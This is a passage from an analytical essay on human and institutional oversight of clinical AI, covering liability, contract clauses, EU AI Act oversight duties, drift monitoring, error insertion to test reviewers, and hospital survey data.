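Berz argues that clinicians have no duty to defer to a model just because it is more accurate than they are in tests. She cites a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of written cases, in which groups of AI models did better than 85% of doctors. But models often do worse in real hospitals than in tests, and the legal standard depends on what a human decision-maker could reasonably understand and act on. In her view, clinicians have a duty to use or rely on AI only if an institution has validated the tool and given them meaningful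 information, both about the tool before they adopt it and about each output.

Her proposal would place more of the burden of justifying a tool on those who design and approve it, but some patients would suffer because their doctors rejected good advice. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment rarely accepted correct advice that contradicted them, and a lenient rule would do little to change that. Berz replies that better average results can hide worse care for minority groups. Both concerns are reasonable, and a hospital could address them with local figures on how often the model is right when its advice differs from the doctor's judgment. If the figure is 90% for patients like the one being treated, a clinician who overrules the model should need a good reason.

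Professional guidelines may eventually settle many such disputes. English courts already treat guidance from bodies such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence as strong evidence of reasonable practice, and expect a doctor who departs from it to explain why. If such a body recommended a model, doctors would take a greater legal risk by ignoring the model's output.

Causation can also defeat a claim. Suppose a hospital negligently failed to turn on its sepsis model, and a patient died of sepsis. His family must show that the model would more likely than not have caught the case in time, which means a probability above 50%. Tuttle and colleagues found that the model caught 62% of cases overall but only 35% in patients under 34. On these figures alone, an average patient's family might succeed on this point, while a 30-year-old's would fail even though the hospital had made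 the same mistake. The family would still have to prove that earlier treatment would have saved him.

An expert could give better evidence by running the model on the patient's own record, if the hospital had kept the data and the developer could supply the same version of the software. Otherwise, the family would be unable to prove its case through no fault of its own. Berz argues that courts can draw an adverse inference from such gaps, assuming that the missing information would have hurt the party that should have kept it. This is fairer to both the patient and the clinician, who does not control the logs.

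Clinicians can also be liable for what they fail to tell patients. Berz says that if a hospital knows a model works less well for a particular group, a patient in that group may be entitled to be told. If nobody has tested the model on the group and no deficit is known, there may be no duty to tell the patient anything. A hospital that never looks for deficits would then have fewer to disclose, although its patients face at least as much risk.

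### Contracts that shift liability

Developers can use contracts to move liability to the user, most simply by stating that the clinician makes the final decision. Bettelheim reports that the developer of software that screened for heart abnormalities escaped liability in an Alabama wrongful death case because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The doctor's role therefore protected the developer, even if the doctor had no practical way to detect the software's errors.

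An indemnification clause goes further by requiring one party to cover the other's losses. Suppose a court awards a patient $1 million and finds the developer 60% at fault and the hospital 40%.

| Who bears the cost | No clause | Hospital indemnifies the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | $600,000 | $0 |
| Hospital | $400,000 | $1,000,000 |

The patient receives the same amount as long as the hospital can pay. But the developer is often the only party able to correct the model, and it no longer has a financial reason to do so. The hospital can insist on better terms only if it has bargaining power. The physician usually doesn't sign the contract and may never see the clause. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's October framework criticises such arrangements.

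A developer may reasonably ask a hospital to cover losses that result when the hospital ignores its instructions, feeds the model bad data or sets a foolish threshold, because the developer cannot control these things. Contract clauses are objectionable when they also make the hospital cover losses from the developer's own mistakes.

Contracts can make it harder for patients to sue. Glenn Cohen, a law professor at Harvard, told Medical Brief that the parties may blame each other while their agreements have already reallocated the liability. A patient may also struggle to find out how a product works, propose a reasonable alternative design, or prove that the AI caused the harm, while the doctor who signed the chart is usually easier to identify.

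### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act approaches the problem from the other end, by requiring organisations to put overseers in a position to do their job. Article 14 tells developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As Sterz and colleagues quote it, the article requires the system to enable an overseer to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

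1. understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret its output correctly;
4. decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The last two requirements give the overseer causal power, while those on understanding and interpretation concern her knowledge. Experiments suggest that the monitoring requirement will be the hardest to meet. Few of Schlicker and colleagues' participants realised that the AI was failing, even when all its answers were wrong. An overseer on a real ward is unlikely to do better if she never learns the outcomes, so a developer or hospital that takes the requirement seriously will need to show her some of them.

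Awareness of automation bias is a much weaker safeguard. Flawed advice misled the physicians in Lahore despite their training. Sterz and colleagues also find it odd that the article names only this bias and does not mention fatigue or motivation. The list also does not require the overseer to understand the system's inputs, though that understanding would have helped anyone looking at the false zeros in Allegheny County.

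Article 26 sets out what deployers owe. Overseers must have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

| Duty | Who owes it |
|---|---|
| Design the system for effective oversight | Developer |
| Identify suitable oversight measures, and build them in or leave them to the deployer | Developer |
| Use the system according to the instructions | Deployer |
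| Choose, train and support the overseers | Deployer |
| Make sure the input data are representative, where the deployer controls them | Deployer |
| Monitor the system and keep its logs | Deployer |

The right-hand column does not include the employee who does the overseeing. Under these two articles, a hospital must name a physician and also give her training, authority and support. A self-employed doctor who buys a system for her own practice is both deployer and overseer, so she must meet the deployer's duties herself. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to *The EU AI Act*.

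The two articles give drivers little protection, because the Act leaves car safety mainly to vehicle approval law and a private motorist does not count as a deployer.

It is also unclear how much oversight will be enough. The Act does not specify what share of errors an overseer should catch, and what counts as "appropriate and proportionate" depends largely on the circumstances. European standards bodies are supposed to provide the details. A company that follows their standards will be presumed to have complied, but Sterz and colleagues point out that courts will still have to decide what "effective" means. Fines also don't compensate an injured patient. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but withdrew it, so patients still depend on other liability laws.

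None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that they will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as scoring individuals' creditworthiness, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Bank staff should therefore benefit from the rules about eight months before physicians do. Hospitals may need the extra time, because only 26% of the hospital representatives in a survey for the EU felt ready for the Act's obligations.

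## Checks made by organisations instead of individual users

The EU's rules place most duties on organisations. Organisations can also check things that no single employee can, because they can pool outputs and outcomes from thousands of cases. A hospital with 30,000 stays a year and sepsis alerts in 14% of them has about 80 alerts a week. If staff record what happened after each alert, the hospital needs just over six weeks to collect the 500 outcomes required to detect a fall in correct alerts from 30% to 25%. A physician who gets one alert a week and learns the outcome of half of them would need about 19 years to collect as many. The hospital also has records of patients who never set off an alert, so its analysts can count missed cases.

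If 10,000 cars each cover 12,000 miles a year, together they cover 1.5 million miles in under five days, a distance that would take one driver 125 years. The manufacturer has to collect the data from those cars before it can be used as evidence.

Even after pooling its cases, a bank can't tell whether refused applicants would have repaid unless it lends to a few of them at random and accepts the losses. Small organisations also have few cases to pool. A hospital with 1,000 stays a year might see 33 cases of sepsis, so it would need almost three years to estimate the model's sensitivity to within ten percentage points.

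### Three layers of oversight for a head scan

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity, which means someone has to assign and train people to do it. They divide it into three layers. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and changes the model, the screen or the way staff work. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts.

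One example is an AI tool that checks head CT scans for bleeding. It highlights suspicious areas, shows the probability of bleeding and moves suspicious scans up the radiologists' queue.

| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | The radiologist reading the scan | Senior radiologists, safety staff, system designers | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies |
| Evidence | The scan, the patient's history, the AI's output | Alert rates, overrides and incident reports | Audits, reports of harm, the approved uses |
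| When | Every scan | Weekly or monthly, and after incidents or updates | Periodic audits, and after serious incidents |
| Powers | Override the output, ask for a second opinion | Retrain, restrict or suspend the AI | Order retraining, withdraw certification |

Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner, and the AI starts to miss small bleeds in its images. A radiologist finds one in a scan that the AI had left at the back of the queue. She corrects the report and files a note, but she can't tell whether the miss was a one-off. At the monthly review, the safety team finds nine notes like hers about the new scanner and one about the three older scanners combined, so it suspends use of the AI with the new scanner and tells the vendor. A compliance officer then checks whether the AI's approval covers that type of scanner and whether the hospital has to notify the regulator.

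The safety team would have found nothing if radiologists had corrected their reports without filing notes. Gaube and colleagues say systemic oversight can fail when logs are incomplete, when averages hide medically important errors, or when staff get used to a fault. Adding a second official overseer can also weaken oversight, because each may leave the job to the other. The researchers found this risk when they applied their framework to hiring. They have tried the framework on paper in four fields, which suggests that it is usable but not that it prevents harm.

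### Green's case for institutional oversight

Ben Green, who ran the pretrial experiments with Yiling Chen, argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Many let an agency use a controversial algorithm if a person reviews its output. Washington State, for example, allows some government uses of facial recognition if high-impact decisions get "meaningful human review".

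According to Green, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what human oversight policies require of them. Requiring oversight then answers objections to a bad algorithm without improving it. The requirement also gives the public a false sense of security and lets vendors and agencies blame junior staff for the algorithm's mistakes.

Green would replace reliance on individual overseers with institutional oversight in two stages. First, an agency must justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that people can oversee it as planned. An algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy fails at this stage, even if a person would review its output. Second, the agency must publish its justification, and it cannot use the algorithm until the public has had a chance to review the justification and a democratic process has approved it.

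The evidence on physicians and online participants mostly supports Green's first claim, though call workers in Allegheny County caught many scores that were too low. The claim that oversight rules legitimise bad algorithms is harder to test, because it depends on what agencies would do without such rules. Some might drop a faulty algorithm, while others might run it with no reviewer. Public review would be slow, and agencies would still need to monitor a model after approving it, because it could go wrong later.

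Hospitals and banks could adopt the first stage without any new law. A hospital committee that plans to rely on physicians to catch a model's errors could ask for evidence of how many they catch.

### What an organisation loses without local staff

Price would go further for medical AI and, according to The Regulatory Review, wants regulators eventually to test whether these tools work safely with little oversight by clinicians. Such tools could help most in places with few specialists, where requiring expert review may leave patients with neither an expert nor the AI.

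The main objection is that removing the individual user loses that person's knowledge of particular cases. An organisation's figures describe the average case and leave out details such as what a borrower says on the phone. Green acknowledges a similar problem in government, where officials need discretion because fixed rules cannot adapt to unforeseen circumstances.

Morgan, Hashem and colleagues (2023), in *'Team-in-the-loop'*, write that oversight in hospitals is often the work of a team. A consultant questions a junior doctor about the reasons for a recommendation, and specialists meet to agree on a treatment. If AI takes over part of this work, staff may become worse at noticing drift or unusual cases, even if the AI does its own part well. Junior doctors may also miss the practice they need to supervise others later. The paper is a conceptual analysis of practice in England and Wales,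 so it does not measure how much skill hospitals would lose.

This objection is a good reason to keep people involved, but not to make them responsible for the model's accuracy. A physician can contribute what she learns from the patient while analysts measure how often the model is right. Price similarly proposes that, in the short term, hospitals should give clinicians clear and limited roles while they remain in the loop.

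### Local validation before use

Silent deployment lets a hospital use its own patients' outcomes to choose a threshold before launch. It can also reveal faults that testing elsewhere missed. The Regulatory Review describes an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed at others, because it had learned to recognise features of the first hospital's surroundings.

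Regulatory clearance is a poor substitute for checks by individual users. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by early December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices had links to registered prospective trials, and only three had studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

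Local validation takes analysts' time and delays the launch. Somebody may also have to read patients' charts to establish who had the condition. At the Boston-area sepsis rate, a precise calibration curve requires data from about 6,000 stays. A hospital with 30,000 stays a year could collect that in ten weeks, but one with 1,000 would need six years, by which time the vendor would probably have replaced the model.

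The small hospital can still make a cruder check by comparing totals. If the model's predicted risks add up to 60 expected cases over a year and only 33 occur, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. This check would detect a model that overstates risk for everyone, but not one that is wrong only for younger patients.

### Monitoring for drift

After launch, a hospital can track the same figures over time. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists discrimination, calibration, accuracy in subgroups, missing data and how often staff override the model. Missing data and override rates are useful early signs because the hospital can measure them before outcomes are known.

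The simplest way for a hospital to monitor an alert system is to count the alerts. If it expects 80 a week and they occur independently, the weekly count has a standard deviation of about 9, the square root of 80. A common rule is to investigate any week when the count is more than three standard deviations from the expected number, which here means 53 or fewer alerts, or 107 or more. If a software fault suppressed half the alerts, the count would fall to about 40 and the hospital would almost certainly notice within a week, while a physician counting only her own alerts would take about 20 weeks.

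Such a chart would raise a false alarm about once in seven years. But a hospital that kept 20 charts, for different wards and age groups, would get a false alarm roughly every four or five months, and someone would have to investigate each one. Real counts also vary with the season and the mix of patients, so the hospital would have to widen the limits or accept more false alarms.

An organisation that pooled users' overrides would have detected the failing AI in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment with heart sounds, although few participants noticed the failure themselves. Judging from the accuracy figures, participants overrode between 9% and 29% of the AI's answers in the first block and 58% in the last. A rise in overrides is a good reason to check a model, although it doesn't prove that the model has become worse, since new staff may trust it less.

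Research offers hospitals little help in choosing a method for monitoring clinical AI. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a scoping review, found 39 relevant sources. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. The only guideline it found had limited advice on which measures and statistical methods to use.

### Inserting known errors

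Monitoring measures the model's performance, but an organisation that relies on reviewers also needs to know how many of the model's errors the reviewers catch. It can find out by secretly adding outputs it knows are wrong to the ones they check. In airport security, for example, software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

Suppose a radiology department inserts 50 wrong AI findings over several months and the radiologists catch 35. The estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 81%. If they also caught 21 real errors over the same period, the AI probably made about 21 / 0.70 = 30, and the radiologists missed about nine. This calculation assumes that the inserted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If they are easier to spot, the department will underestimate how many real errors it misses.

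Price suggests another method, in which experts check random samples of a product's work. This uses real errors, but it is slow if they are rare. If 2% of the AI's findings are wrong and radiologists catch 70% of these, then 0.6% of findings are uncaught errors. An expert who rechecked 500 findings would expect to find only three. Inserting errors is therefore a quicker way to measure how well reviewers catch mistakes, but random samples are better for finding out what kinds of mistakes the model makes.

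Inserting errors takes up reviewers' time and can damage their trust. The software also has to reveal each inserted error before anyone treats a patient or pays out a loan because of it. Carmakers cannot safely test drivers this way on public roads, though they can on a test track, as Victor and colleagues did.

The Lahore experiments tested physicians this way by including flawed advice, and they revealed a weakness that the physicians' training certificates would not have shown. But the experiments used written cases, so a hospital would have to test its own staff to learn how often they catch errors. It should also count the correct outputs they reject.

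### Passing uncertain cases to a person

An organisation can also let the model handle cases it is confident about and pass the rest to a person. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for prostate MRI scans. If the model is highly confident that a patient has no significant cancer, its output becomes the final diagnosis. All other scans go to a radiologist. The paper cites research in which this kind of AI triage reduced radiologists' workload by 12.5%.

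Letting a model clear some scans gives radiologists more time for each remaining scan, but no radiologist looks at the ones it clears. If the model clears 125 of every 1,000 scans and 1% of those patients have cancer, it misses about one cancer per 1,000 patients. By the rule of three, the hospital would need to follow up about 300 cleared patients and find no significant cancers to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. The model would have to process about 2,400 scans to clear that many. Follow-up would use some of the time the model saves.

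Deferral also works only if the model's stated confidence falls when a case is unfamiliar. A model can report high confidence in wrong readings of images from a new scanner, and it would then clear the scans that a radiologist most needed to see. As with confidence displays, passing a doubtful case to a person helps only if the person judges it better than the model does. Underwriters did not do better than the model on complicated car loans.

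Shojaei and colleagues analyse the law without testing the system. They find that the EU AI Act covers human oversight much more extensively than the EU's Medical Device Regulation, and that both leave gaps in their guidance. Manufacturers are mainly responsible for monitoring such a product after launch, but they depend on hospitals for evidence of how it performs.

### Contractual promises

Kelly proposes that a vendor should promise a hospital three things about its model: that it is reliable, which includes being calibrated; that it works consistently for the groups of patients it is meant for; and that its stated uncertainty increases when it is given unfamiliar data.

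The vendor would supply evidence for each promise, and the hospital's governance team and clinical safety officer would check it before launch, every year and after each update. If calibration became materially worse than at launch, the parties would look for the cause and recalibrate, retrain or possibly suspend the model. Kelly calls this arrangement a professional compact. It does not settle who is legally liable.

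A breach is hard to define. Kelly suggests that a statistically significant increase in calibration error could count, but significance depends heavily on the number of patients. If 10,000 patients have a stated risk of 20%, an observed rate of 21% would be significantly different, although the difference would rarely matter for treatment. With 100 patients at the same stated risk, even an observed rate of 27% would not be significantly different. A large hospital could therefore declare a breach over a trivial error, while a small hospital could not declare one over a serious error. A contract would work better if it specified the size of error that matters, such as five percentage points, and the number of cases needed to judge it.

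The proposal includes an illustrative case but no trial. A hospital could easily write the promises down, but verifying them requires the same staff and data as local validation and monitoring.

### How many hospitals check their models

ONC reports that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in their records software in 2024. Of these, 82% had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, 74% had evaluated some for bias, and 79% had monitored or evaluated some after launch. The share that had checked most or all of their models rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024 for accuracy, and from 44% to 57% for bias. These figures are slightly higher than those of Everson and colleagues, who used the same 2024 survey, probably because the two analyses treated missing answers differently. A separate analysis for 2023, reported in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*, had similar results, with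 61% of hospitals that had models testing them for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias.

Few hospitals said that they did no checks. In 2024, 15% said they did not know whether anyone had evaluated their models for accuracy, and 18% did not know whether anyone monitored them after launch. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, usually its chief information officer, so ward physicians at these hospitals are unlikely to know either.

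About three quarters of hospitals said several groups were accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. ONC compares this with banks, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check the models. But banks give each group a different job, whereas a hospital with four accountable groups may not have decided which one looks at the monthly figures.

Checks seem to be weakest after launch. Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) reports that almost all health systems now have committees to approve new AI tools, but raises the question of who checks for drift 18 months later. In an advisory on AI for heart disease and stroke, Jain, Goto and colleagues (2025) found that local validation and later monitoring both vary considerably.

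*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports a review of 12 clinical deployments. Nearly all had involved clinicians during development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the AI after launch. Yesil concludes that human oversight ends once the software goes live, but the review doesn't establish this, because some hospitals may have had arrangements that the studies did not mention. The review is also compatible with ONC's 79%, because a hospital's data team can monitor a model even if clinicians have no regular way to report what they see. Without those reports, however, the team would miss problems like those in the radiologist's discrepancy notes.

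### Large and small hospitals

ONC found large differences in which hospitals used predictive AI in 2024:

| Type of hospital | Share using predictive AI |
|---|---|
| 400 beds or more | 96% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% |
| Independent | 37% |
| Urban | 81% |
| Rural | 56% |

Larger hospitals and those in multi-hospital systems were also more likely to evaluate their models locally. Healthcare Dive reports that money may be one reason. Another is that a hospital system can validate a model once, with pooled data and one team of analysts, although it still needs to check for differences between its hospitals.

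Small hospitals therefore have fewer models but check them less. Price notes that hospitals without support staff tend to rely on clinicians instead, so the physicians with the most checking to do may also have the least help. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI clinical use guide* (2025) says that smaller organisations may need to set up their own governance for AI. A hospital with 1,000 stays a year could set up that governance, but it would have too few cases for a precise check. It would do better to pool data with similar hospitals, or to buy only models tested in hospitals like its own.

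### What users still need to know

If an organisation checks the model properly, a physician does not need to know its AUC or study its training data, but she still needs the results that affect her decision about a particular patient. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, recommends that a screen showing a low risk should also show how often the model misses cases in that patient's subgroup, instead of an average for all patients.

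Based on Tuttle and colleagues' figures, the sepsis model misses about 65% of cases in patients under 34. That number alone could alarm a physician unnecessarily, because only 0.7% of these patients have sepsis. After a stay without an alert, the chance is still about 0.5%. A more useful message would be "No alert: risk about 5 in 1,000, compared with 7 in 1,000 for all patients this age." She could then see that the missing alert is very weak evidence and that she should rely on her examination.

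Like a loan officer, a clinician needs a short list of the model's inputs. If the safety team suspends the model for one scanner or changes a threshold, she needs to see a notice before her next shift, on the screen where the output appears. If nobody has tested the model on patients like hers, the screen should show that too.

Finally, a radiologist needs a quick way to report a suspicious output, and a reply when she does. If she learns that her note helped to identify a faulty scanner setting, she has a reason to file another. The safety team depends on these notes because she is the only person who has seen both the scan and the patient.
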